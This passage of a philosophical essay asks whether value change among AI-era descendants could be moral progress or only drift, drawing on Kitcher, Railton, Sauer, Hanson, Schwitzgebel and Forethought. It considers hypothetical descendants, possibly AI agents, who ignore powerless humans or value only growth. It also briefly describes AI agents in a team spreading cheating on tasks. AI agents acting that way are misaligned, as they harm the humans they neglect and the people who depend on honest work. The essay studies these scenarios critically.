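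In a human society, self-interest can give people some reason to care for dependants. A healthy man may want good services for disabled people because an accident could disable him. The descendants have no such reason to look after humans, unless they could become powerless humans themselves.

### Unrest, and people who speak for others

Peter Railton's theory, in which unrest among neglected groups pushes a society to meet their demands, seems more promising. He calls an arrangement socially rational to the extent that people would approve of it if they had full and vivid information and gave equal weight to the interests of everyone affected. Pressure from a neglected group and its allies can bring a society closer to this standard. His examples include rebellions against feudalism and movements for the vote, religious freedom and collective bargaining.

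Such pressure can start to build even while everyone believes the society is just. People whose interests the society neglects may become alienated and demoralised, and authority may lose its influence over them. These effects help explain why they later come to see the arrangement as unfair.

Railton explains when the mechanism fails. A group may be too scattered or weak to mobilise, or may face overwhelming repression. Or its members' upbringing may have shaped their wants so that they don't feel frustrated even though others discount their interests. New World slavery, which he describes as one of the most brutally exclusionary arrangements ever, appeared late in history and lasted for centuries. He expects norms to approach social rationality sooner where nearly everyone can harm everyone else, as with theft and violence, than where the capacity for harm is very unequal.

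Case D combines nearly all the conditions for failure. The humans are weak, and the descendants could stop them if they resisted. The humans may lose morale, but this wouldn't affect the descendants if they didn't depend on human work. The descendants might even bring up humans to want only what they will get. Kitcher would then have trouble finding an altruism failure, since no evident wish would go unmet. Railton could still say that the descendants were neglecting the humans' interests, because he doesn't equate people's interests with what they want.

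Railton's theory therefore condemns Case D but predicts that unrest would not end it. The objection that some groups can't mobilise counts against his mechanism as a complete explanation of progress, but not against his standard, which gives equal weight to everyone's interests whether or not they can cause trouble. A descendant could accept everything Railton says about the causes of unrest and still ask why she should adopt a point of view from which human interests count as much as her own.

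Sauer thinks that Kitcher's and Railton's theories, when combined, answer Buchanan and Powell. People feel strong altruism towards their relatives, including very young and disabled ones, so they will mobilise for those who can't do so themselves. Railton also noticed the problem, writing in a footnote that children and future generations cannot exert pressure, and that we have to see how people come to include others within their own interests to explain the pressure on their behalf.

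Sauer's proposal plausibly explains some reforms, since determined parents can do a great deal for a disabled child. It works less well for an orphan, and worse for a pig, whose relatives have no political power. And if the disabled child counts only because her parents would make trouble, she would stop counting if they stopped loving her, yet most people think that an unloved child has at least as strong a claim to help.

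Whether anyone would speak for the humans in Case D depends on who the descendants are. If they are altered humans, the first generation may have unaltered parents and siblings and defend them fiercely, though that attachment would probably fade as the family connection grew distant. AI agents would have no human relatives, but some might be attached to people they had worked with. In Case D, however, the descendants by stipulation give human wishes no weight, so none of them is attached in this way. Relatives of the kind Sauer describes could help to prevent Case D, or to end it if attachments later formed, but their attachment can't explain what is wrong with it while nobody powerful cares about the humans.

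### What the other views say about Case D

The proceduralist's verdict depends on who takes part in the conversation. Kitcher's ideal conversation includes all human beings, and well-informed humans would hardly endorse an arrangement that ignores their wishes, so Case D is not progress by his definition. If only the descendants took part, they might endorse it unanimously. A pure proceduralist can't use the procedure to choose between these conversations, because someone has to decide whom to admit before it begins.

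Hearing the humans would not be enough either, because they might accept almost any terms if they had to bargain with descendants who didn't need them. Kitcher's requirement that participants respond sympathetically to one another would prevent this, but only if the descendants accepted it. The humans would at least still exist, and a moral inquiry could start from their complaints, whereas in Case C everyone who might have objected is gone.

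The pluralist verdict is clearer. Buchanan and Powell count a better understanding of moral standing as one kind of progress. If the descendants made standing depend on power, they would reverse that progress and lose what they inherited from the human rights movement, which would be moral regression in Buchanan and Powell's terms.

Buchanan and Powell use Tocqueville's aristocrat to illustrate the argument that great inequality distorts moral judgment. This argument gives a reason to distrust the descendants if they call the change an improvement. But the evidence for it concerns human beings, and the descendants might understand humans perfectly. They would also be right that humans are less capable, whereas men who believed the same of women were wrong. Correcting factual errors did much to discredit earlier forms of exclusion, but it might therefore change nothing here. Buchanan and Powell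 would have to rely directly on the judgment that lesser ability does not cancel a being's moral standing.

An expressivist can make that judgment without showing that the arrangement is unstable or inefficient. If she opposes disregarding people because they are weak, she opposes it in Case D too, and the descendants' contentment is part of what she condemns. Lenman withholds a moral verdict from distant aliens because we will never have to live with them, but that reason doesn't apply here, since the humans and the descendants live together. She may have no argument that would persuade the descendants, but she may also have none that would persuade a contented slaveholder whom she condemns.

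She should also ask why she opposes Case D. Many people today keep farm animals confined and powerless and give their wishes little weight, partly because it is profitable and the animals can't resist. If she objects to Case D because the victims have wishes and can't defend them, she has a reason to object to much of this treatment too. If she objects only because the victims are human, she can still side with her own species, but she can't then criticise the descendants simply for being partial to their own kind.

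## Could value change among AI-era descendants be progress?

If the descendants in Case D began to give weight to human wishes, it might be because somebody persuaded them, or because descendants who ignored humans kept losing ground to those who didn't. The humans would probably be equally glad either way, but philosophers disagree about whether both changes would be moral progress. Case B raises the same question about digital minds that can suffer. Concern for them spreads, as in Case A, but only because agents who have it outcompete agents who lack it. Most people would call the result better, but the change happened without regard to whether it was better, so it fits the descriptions of both drift and progress.

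### Does it matter how a change came about?

Buchanan and Powell think a change is not moral progress in any significant sense if it happens by luck, through causes people can't control, and nothing people did or wanted contributed to it. Progress in the strong sense must involve either better moral capacities or the use of the ones people already have. One of their test cases, a disease that dies out by itself, fails this condition.

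Sauer complains that they give no reason for this beyond finding the difference important. He keeps the distinction but treats both kinds as moral progress. Narrow progress is improvement in morality itself, and wide progress also includes any other morally welcome social change. He argues that one rarely happens without the other. An American's chance of being killed by lightning has fallen thirty-seven-fold since the start of the twentieth century, and even this improvement took a great deal of cooperation in forecasting, medicine and education. Such improvements also change attitudes. When fewer children die, people become less willing to accept any child's death.

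Sauer adds that the standards for progress and regress should match. If only changes that work through moral capacities count as progress, then climate change, an unintended result of driving to work and running factories, can't count as moral regress. Buchanan and Powell could accept this more easily than he suggests, by saying that the warming itself is a disaster and that the moral failure began when people knew about it and carried on. His point about attitudes is a bigger problem for them, but it is a generalisation about human beings and may not hold for other kinds of agent.

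Case B also differs from the disease example. A disease can die out without any change in anyone's morality, whereas by the end of Case B nearly every agent gives weight to beings that most agents used to ignore, although no agent has changed its mind. Selection can explain why a trait is common in a group without explaining why any particular member has it. If a choir turns away people who can't read music, that explains why all its singers can, but Anna, one of the singers, can read music because she had lessons. In the same way, competition explains why concern for digital minds is common in Case B, but an individual agent may care about them because it has thought hard about suffering.

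The description of Case B therefore doesn't determine whether it meets Buchanan and Powell's condition. If the successful agents understand better than their rivals which beings have moral standing, then the population's moral understanding has improved, even though competition caused the improvement. If they have only a reflex that stops them from harming digital minds, no moral capacity has improved, and the change is merely welcome.

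### Selection by human interests

Sauer has another reason not to look down on changes that spread by selection, which is that he thinks cultural selection favours moral improvement. People pass on their norms with small changes, and some versions spread more than others. They often copy norms without understanding them, much as the Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon learn to prepare manioc, a root that contains cyanide. The Tukanoans scrape it, grate it, wash it and leave the solid part for two days before baking it. Skipping a step would poison people, but so slowly that the cook might never learn what the step was for. In Sauer's view, norms of cooperation likewise contain more knowledge than any one person has.

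Sauer argues that selection improves norms because human interests help determine which norms survive. People can compare societies, copy what works elsewhere and move to places that treat them better. His example is the law of the German city of Magdeburg. By 1038, the city's success had led other towns to copy its laws, and more than 80 cities adopted its charter over the next few centuries. Under this law, a man was no longer liable for a murder committed by his son, a change similar to the reform of the law of retaliation that spared the killer's child. Sauer points out that punishment deters better when it falls on the offender, so towns with the new rule were better places to live. The law became fairer even though the townspeople may have cared only about safety.

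He uses the same idea against Buchanan and Powell's claim that selection can't explain concern for people who have nothing to offer. In a growing city, people benefit from dealing fairly with strangers. The next generation learns a simple rule, to be nice to people in general, and applies it even to people who can give them nothing in return. The rule spread because it was useful, but those who learned it may care about others for their own sake.

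The argument depends on several conditions. People must be able to see and copy how others live. They must be able to leave, or at least to make keeping them a burden. Treating more people fairly must benefit a society by bringing more cooperation. And societies must compete mainly by attracting people, since a society that grows by conquest needs to please only its soldiers.

In Sauer's own history, the last condition failed when the first states arose. He describes these states as catastrophic for almost everyone except their rulers. Farmers worked long hours and gave up much of their harvest, and states often exterminated people who refused to join. States still replaced most bands of hunter-gatherers, who were freer and healthier. Selection favoured arrangements that served the people with the power to decide which ones survived, and for several thousand years those arrangements did not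 serve most people.

### Would the conditions hold among AI agents?

Copying is the easiest condition to meet, because a computer can copy an agent exactly. But the agents might not choose what to copy. If firms run them, the firms will copy the agents that earn the most, and the relevant interests will be those of owners and customers. Human interests could still influence which agents spread, at least while humans do the choosing and understand what they are choosing. Digital minds would benefit only if the customers cared about them. Shoppers have long had a similar power over how chickens are treated, and most have chosen cheaper meat over better treatment.

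The condition that people can leave looks doubtful too. A digital mind that runs on somebody else's computer may have nowhere to go. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, points out that many oppressed groups won better treatment by protesting, striking and persuading. Chickens can't do this, and designers could build digital minds that never complain and even enjoy their servitude.

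Whether general kindness benefits an agent depends on how hard it is to be selective. Suppose an agent deals with ten strangers, seven of whom are useful. Treating a stranger well uses 1 unit of the agent's resources, and a useful stranger gives back 3. An agent that treats all ten well gains 7 × 3 − 10 × 1 = 11 units. Another agent first checks each stranger, which uses *c* units per check, and treats only the useful ones well. It gains 7 × (3 − 1) − 10*c* = 14 − 10*c* units. Kindness to everyone therefore gains more only if *c* is greater than 0.3.

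A medieval merchant may easily have found it harder to work out which strangers were worth treating well than to treat them all well. An AI agent might be able to inspect a digital mind's records with almost no effort. Selection would then favour agents that cared about useful digital minds and neglected the rest. It could still favour general concern if agents refused to deal with anyone who mistreated a helpless mind, but some agents would need a reason to start refusing. Case B is therefore possible, but Sauer's argument gives little reason to expect it.

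Norms could spread quickly among AI agents without improving, because easy copying doesn't by itself favour the better norm. If one agent in a team cheats on a task and its result is accepted, the others might learn that cheating works and begin to cheat too, although the people who rely on their work would be worse off.

### Verdicts on Case B

Suppose that concern for digital minds wins anyway. Kitcher's original account counts this as progress because it remedies altruism failures, and his definition doesn't mention how the change came about. Smith's narrower reading counts only failures that hinder cooperation, and it may even favour Case B over Case A. If concern helps agents compete because it helps them cooperate, it serves the function which that reading assigns to morality. By the test in Kitcher's later book, Case B is progress if the participants in an ideal conversation, including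 the digital minds, would endorse the change and go on endorsing it. They would probably reach the same verdict about Case A, since the outcomes are the same.

A pure proceduralist has to disagree, because there was no inquiry that could make the result progress. Roth and Jaeggi would also hesitate, because it isn't clear that anybody solved a problem or learned from experience. For example, an agent that disappeared after losing its customers did not learn that it should have been kinder.

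An expressivist can approve of the outcome however it arose. But if she admires people who are well informed and imaginative, she will admire concern that comes from understanding what suffering is like more than concern that is only a reflex. She might call Case B a great improvement and still wish the agents had reached it the way they do in Case A. She should also consider what happened to the agents without concern. If they were digital minds that could suffer, and competition destroyed millions of them, the process that brought about the improvement also harmed them.

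The dispute combines two questions that seem best kept separate. Whether the new morality is better than the old one need not depend on its origin, since the digital minds receive the same consideration in both cases. But its origin does affect what is likely to happen next. Agents that care about suffering because of an argument have some reason to keep caring when doing so becomes expensive. In Case B, concern survives only while it is profitable, and the same competition would remove it if a cheaper way of using digital minds appeared. The advantage of reasons over selection is a matter of degree, because agents can also argue themselves out of a good norm, and stable competitive pressure may preserve one for a very long time.

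### Will improvements last?

Braddock and Rosenberg doubt that changes in values will last, even when they are made for good reasons. They are responding to Kitcher, whose account of moral truth requires some norms to survive every later improvement. An adaptation to one environment can be a handicap in another, as a polar bear's white coat will be if the ice melts. They imagine a future in which cheap fusion power has ended scarcity, so failing to respond to other people's wishes does hardly any harm. The norms that remedied such failures would no longer be needed, and people might forget them. In extreme scarcity, by contrast, two people who share food equally may both die when one could have lived. Over enough time, norms might cycle or change without any pattern.

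They point out that scientific theories can converge on the laws of nature because those laws presumably stay the same. Ethics has no similar fixed target if its task is to solve the problems that each environment creates.

Part of this worry disappears if norms state the conditions under which they apply. "Share food when sharing lets everyone live" is equally sound in famine and in plenty, though it gives no guidance in the first case and is hardly needed in the second. Kitcher could say that such norms survive even when people have no occasion to use them. But this reply works only while the agents stay roughly the same, and descendants who can redesign their own needs could change the problems of ethics more thoroughly than any ice age did. Kitcher expects honesty to last because people will always need information from one another, but agents who could inspect each other's memories might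 have no use for a rule against lying.

The economist Robin Hanson worries about a different kind of instability. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes his view that cultural evolution works well only if variety and selection pressure are high enough relative to how fast the environment changes and how much cultures drift by themselves. Otherwise cultures become maladaptive. According to *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a summary of a 2024 talk, he thinks competition between cultures has declined greatly in the last few centuries, because far fewer separate cultures exist and less war and famine occurs to eliminate them. In *Staying Like Foragers*, Hanson suggests that wealth, health and peace have let people drift back towards the moral preferences of foragers, which come more naturally to people than the preferences of farmers.

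Sauer and Hanson both think that selection produced much of what we call progress, but they draw nearly opposite conclusions about the present. Sauer expects prosperity and security to make people more tolerant and cooperative, which then makes them more prosperous. Hanson fears that the same comforts have removed the discipline that kept cultures working. If he is right, some changes that Sauer counts as improvements may not last, but they could still have been improvements. For example, a society that looks after people who can't work may be better than one that abandons them, even if it is less adaptive.

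Competing AI agents could bring back the variety and selection pressure that Hanson thinks we lack. That would be good news only for someone who valued adaptation itself. The agents who did best under that pressure might be those in Case C, who value only growth.

### Why a random walk looks like progress

Any judgment of these futures relies on values that people hold today, and those values may themselves be the result of drift. In *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?*, Schwitzgebel (2025) illustrates this possibility with a simple model in which a culture's morality consists of 26 values, one for each letter of the alphabet, each between −1 and +1. One culture might rate racial equality at +0.8 and another at −0.3. On what he calls the Random Walk Theory, these numbers shift at random over time and there is no real progress.

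A few added assumptions show why such a random walk would look like progress to the people at the end of it. Suppose each of the 26 values moves up or down by 0.1 every century, with equal chances, and the distance between two moralities is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in their values. After *t* centuries, the average squared distance from the starting morality is 26 × 0.1² × *t*, or 0.26*t*, provided that the values stay clear of their limits. The typical distance is then √(0.26*t*).

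| Morality of | Typical distance from today's morality |
|---|---|
| 16 centuries ago | 2.04 |
| 9 centuries ago | 1.53 |
| 4 centuries ago | 1.02 |
| 1 century ago | 0.51 |
| Today | 0 |
| 1 century from now | 0.51 |
| 4 centuries from now | 1.02 |

Even if values drifted without direction, someone who judged each period by how close its values were to her own would see sixteen centuries of steady improvement, followed by decline. A person who lived four centuries ago and judged the same history this way would see improvement up to her own time and decline ever since.

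Karnofsky addresses the suspicion that all talk of moral progress is circular. He says he means changes that the reader endorses for a good reason, such as that they come closer to an objective truth or result from better knowledge and reasoning. He doesn't think morality is objective himself. He compares it with taste in art, which he considers subjective but still possible to cultivate. He cares what a future version of himself who had reflected and learned more would think of his choices. To readers who see the growing acceptance of homosexuality as just another random change, he says only that he and they deeply disagree.

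This reply is right that later views aren't necessarily better. If a future Holden had spent the intervening years absorbing propaganda, his opinion would deserve no special respect. But the reply doesn't show that our idea of better reasoning hasn't drifted too. People whose values had drifted at random could also sincerely believe that they had reasoned their way to them.

Sauer answers by imagining a society of chess players in which the game works badly for many people. Some of them protest and ask for rules more like those of poker. The new rules suit more people, neighbouring societies copy them, and only a minority wants to go back. Sauer's point is that history is like this, and not like waking up one morning as a poker player and looking down on chess, because the later standards grew out of complaints people made under the earlier ones.

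This suggests a test with two questions. Would people at the start, if they knew what the change would be like, have had reasons of their own to accept it? Would people at the end refuse to go back, even if they fully understood the old way of life? A random walk would usually fail, because each side would typically prefer its own values. Abolition does fairly well on this test, since many slaveholders professed a duty to love their neighbours, and the slaves hardly needed new values to want their freedom. But a committed slaveholder might still have refused, so the test can't be a vote, and using it requires a moral judgment about whose reasons count.

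The accounts of progress escape the illusion to different degrees:

- Kitcher's functional view doesn't score a morality by its closeness to ours. It asks whether people have solved a problem, and sometimes the answer will be that our ancestors did better. But when functions conflict, he relies on an egalitarian stance that could itself be a product of drift.
- A pure proceduralist can dismiss a random walk at once, because no inquiry guided it. Her trust in a conversation among equals is open to the same suspicion as Kitcher's stance.
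- Buchanan and Powell don't treat the present list of values as final, and they ask whether people formed their judgments in conditions that favour good reasoning. This protects them well against factual errors and less well against a drift in basic concerns.
- An expressivist escapes the crude version if she ranks outlooks by qualities such as knowledge and imagination, and is ready to find that some earlier people had more of them. She can't step outside all her standards at once to check whether those have drifted too.

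Realism doesn't fully avoid this problem either. A realist believes in moral facts that don't change, but she judges the past by her present beliefs about those facts, and those beliefs could be the result of random changes.

### Can a trend be evidence?

Schwitzgebel proposes an empirical test. If there is a correct value of, say, +0.8 on some question, and history tends towards it, then cultures near it should stay there, and cultures that start at −0.6 should slowly approach it. He calls such values magnetic. If values instead change in a random walk, no value should be hard to leave, and trends should not last. A survey of many cultures over centuries or millennia could in principle distinguish these theories, though he admits it would be difficult to do well.

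One reader objected that a random walk might have momentum, so that a culture moving in one direction tends to keep going. Its path would then look like an arc even if early accidents alone had set its direction. Schwitzgebel replied that comparing cultures may therefore be better than following a single one, since separate cultures should drift in different directions. Such comparisons are harder now that most cultures influence one another, and they would be harder still with AI agents descended from a few common models.

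The test also can't show that a magnet is morally good. François Kammerer suggested to Schwitzgebel that history's arc might follow the dominance of capitalism rather than morality. Another reader suggested that larger cooperating groups outcompete smaller ones, so loyalty expands from clans to tribes, nations and finally humanity. If every population of AI agents ended up valuing only growth, growth would be a perfect magnet, but we would still have to judge Case C morally.

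Hanson draws nearly the opposite lesson from steady trends. In *Testing Moral Progress*, he argues that a rational learner's expectations should follow a random walk, because she can't foresee which way new information will move them. Suppose I am 60% sure that eating meat is wrong, and I expect that a year of reading will, on average, leave me 80% sure. Then I should already be 80% sure. So if people had been learning rationally about morality, we should not see the steady trends that Huemer reports. Hanson notes that national values differ along two main factors and that one of these correlates strongly with wealth, which suggests that something besides learning influences them.

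This argument applies to ideal learners, and Huemer doesn't claim that people are ideal learners. If everyone starts with the same prejudice and overcomes it slowly, their opinions will move steadily in one direction. The argument is more useful as advice, because anyone who can foresee that she would approve of a change after learning more has a reason to move towards it now. This is roughly what Karnofsky means by getting ahead of moral progress.

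### Different, or worse?

Improvement and drift can also happen side by side. Abolition enormously benefited people who had been treated terribly, as nearly anyone who knew the facts would agree. Values such as closeness to one's extended family, or pride in defending one's honour, seem to have changed without any comparable direction. If both patterns continue, later generations may treat more beings well while their ideas about family, honour and much else move further from ours. We could be tempted to call the better treatment progress and the drift degeneration.

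An expressivist can think that values have changed for the worse without believing in moral facts. The obvious objection is that if nothing is better or worse, values that drift away from ours are merely different. This is right about values that we regard as optional. A person who prefers spontaneity to planning needn't think that a more careful generation has declined. But someone who thinks that people ought to care for their elderly relatives will think that a world in which nobody does has lost something, and an expressivist can agree with her, even if the change was random.

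The boundary between the two patterns is also less clear than it looks. Abolition took something slaveholders valued. We call it a plain gain because we think they had no right to what they lost, which is a moral judgment and not just an observation that some people benefited.

Some writers use "value drift" more narrowly, to mean forgetting which changes count as improvements. By this definition, people can revise their morality a great deal without drifting, as long as they judge each revision by standards they still hold. A society that extends its concern to digital minds because it already cares about suffering has not drifted. Case C does involve drift, because the growth-seekers have replaced everyone who remembered the earlier standards. The definition is useful because it allows us to revise our values while staying loyal to them. It is less useful for slow changes, in which each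 generation approves of the next step but the original standards still disappear.

### What if there are no moral facts to converge on?

Forethought asks whether the people in power after advanced AI arrives would come to agree on what makes a future good and want to bring it about. It gives little weight to the spread of liberal values so far as evidence that they would. That spread may have been a single trend that could have gone differently, for instance if Germany had won the Second World War. It may also depend on an economy in which human labour is valuable, and advanced AI could end that.

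Present agreement may also be misleading. People with very different values all want health and wealth, because these help with almost any goal. Once everybody has plenty of both, the differences in their values will matter more. For example, someone who thinks only pleasure matters might aim for a state of undifferentiated bliss in which hardly any preferences remain. That state would have little value to someone who thinks a good life consists in satisfying one's preferences. The essay compares moral reflection to a walk by two people who set out from the same spot in slightly different directions. They are still close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles.

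AI advisers could correct factual mistakes and errors in reasoning, and let each person explore the results of millions of years of reflection. But people might ask for advice only on how to pursue the values they already have, as politicians choose advisers who share their outlook. They might also reject the results of that reflection, because an argument that would persuade someone after a million years of thought may mean nothing to her today, just as a Sumerian priest would have struggled to see why online privacy matters.

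Forethought then turns to the case where there are no independent moral facts, focusing on subjectivism, the view that what is better depends on a person's preferences. In the simplest version, one outcome is better than another if I prefer it, so society would converge on the right values only by coming to share mine, which is very unlikely. A more sophisticated subjectivist appeals to what she would prefer after ideal reflection. If there were one correct way to reflect, different people might still reach the same values. But a subjectivist doubts that such questions have correct answers, so she has no obvious reason to accept that one method is correct. People who choose their own methods must decide how far to trust their intuitions, how much to value simplicity and how far they are willing to move from their present views. Even two people who became utilitarians could disagree about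 which experiences are best. Forethought concludes that a subjectivist shouldn't expect society to converge on a view she would endorse.

The essay offers hardly more reason for confidence under moral realism. Even if there are moral facts, people might learn them and not care, or avoid learning them because the truth would be demanding and strange.

The argument against convergence is persuasive, but it matters so much to Forethought because Forethought also assumes that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. On that assumption, a small disagreement about what is best can mean losing nearly all of that value. If many different futures would be about equally good, far less agreement is needed. Progress doesn't require convergence either. On Kitcher's account, two traditions can improve forever without converging, and Buchanan and Powell measure improvement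 from where we are now. If Forethought is right, people without moral facts to guide them will probably miss the best future by one another's standards, but they could still make the world much better.

Forethought places more hope in trade. One group might fill the Milky Way with the kind of society it prefers and leave other galaxies to a group with different values, and each could get most of what it wanted. This would work only if power were not too concentrated and nobody gained by threatening to do what others hate. Trade also would not protect beings with nothing to offer, unless some of the parties cared about them.

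Selection could upset such plans. The essay mentions the possibility that competition determines the long-term future, even though nearly everyone shares a moral view and would have chosen differently. It also describes a more hopeful kind of selection, in which people who save and invest gain a growing share of the world's wealth. People who care about others far in the future have more reason to save, so altruists might come to control the future by being patient. This would be a version of Case B, with the same weakness. Patience serves any long-term goal, including growth for its own sake, so the winners could just as well be the agents of Case C.

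### Studying future values, and shaping them

Despite this uncertainty, Danaher argues in *Axiological Futurism* for a field devoted to the systematic study of how values are likely to change and how they should. He observes that forecasts often assume enormous changes in technology and hardly any in what people care about. He thinks the field would be useful if our present values are wrong, because we may be able to correct them sooner, and also if they are right, because we need to know what threatens them.

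Danaher accepts that nobody can predict future values precisely, and recommends mapping a range of possibilities. To the objection that we can't imagine a morality very different from our own, he replies that historians and anthropologists do this regularly. A historian can work out what it was like to believe that the sun went round the earth without believing it herself. This seems right about understanding, but understanding how future agents might think doesn't tell us whether to welcome them. Danaher also admits that people may find it hard to feel any attachment to an unfamiliar morality.

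Even a reliable forecast of future values would leave open how we should respond to it. *The Normative Significance of Future Moral Revolutions* (Danaher and Hopster 2022) distinguishes eight ways in which the prospect of such revolutions might bear on our present norms, without defending any of them as correct. The accounts of progress at least rule out adopting a value now merely because it will be popular later. For example, a forecast that concern for digital minds will spread because it is profitable would give us no reason to share that concern, but a forecast that people will come to share it after learning more about those minds would give us a reason, though not a conclusive one.

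People could also try to control how values change. Rini (2015), in a guest post on Schwitzgebel's blog, warns that those who benefit from existing power structures will probably control the technology for shaping future moral attitudes, and they might use it to produce generations less willing to question harmful norms. Future people may also resent the influence even though they can't escape it, and trying to direct their morality may fail to respect them as free agents.

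One can imagine leaving human descendants to work out their own values, though every upbringing has some influence. Developers can't stay neutral in this way with AI agents, because training an agent affects what it will value. They can still choose whether to train agents to hold fixed values or to examine the values they start with. Fixed values would preserve our mistakes, including any that Buchanan and Powell would expect later generations to discover. Agents that revise their values might correct those mistakes, or might reason their way to something like Case C. How much freedom to give them depends partly on whether they start with enough concern for others to notice when a revision has gone wrong.
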